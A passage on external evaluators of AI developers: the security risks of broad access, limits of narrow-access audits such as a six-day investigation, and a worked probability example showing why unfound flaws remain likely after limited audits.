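Giving more people access to a developer's secrets creates more ways to steal them. Attackers have already targeted the evaluator METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and ran up a large bill, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with employee-level access at several developers would be an even more attractive target.

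A careful company has good reasons to limit what evaluators take away or publish. Those reasons are less convincing when the company limits what evaluators can examine on its own premises and equipment. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a secure on-site environment. If that environment works, concern about theft is a weak reason to let assessors interview only approved staff, although employees could still reveal trade secrets in conversation.

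An audit with narrow access may also reassure people without having tested much. METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. They disclosed these limits, so readers could give the findings less weight.

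Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company has a serious hidden flaw. An evaluator with full access would find such a flaw 80% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If this evaluator finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 12%. If an evaluator with narrow access, who would find the flaw only 20% of the time, finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 35%. If four such evaluators work independently and all find nothing, it falls to about 21%, which is still higher than after one evaluation with full access. The public would see "no serious problems found" in all three cases, and could tell them apart only if the evaluators were free to describe what the company had withheld.
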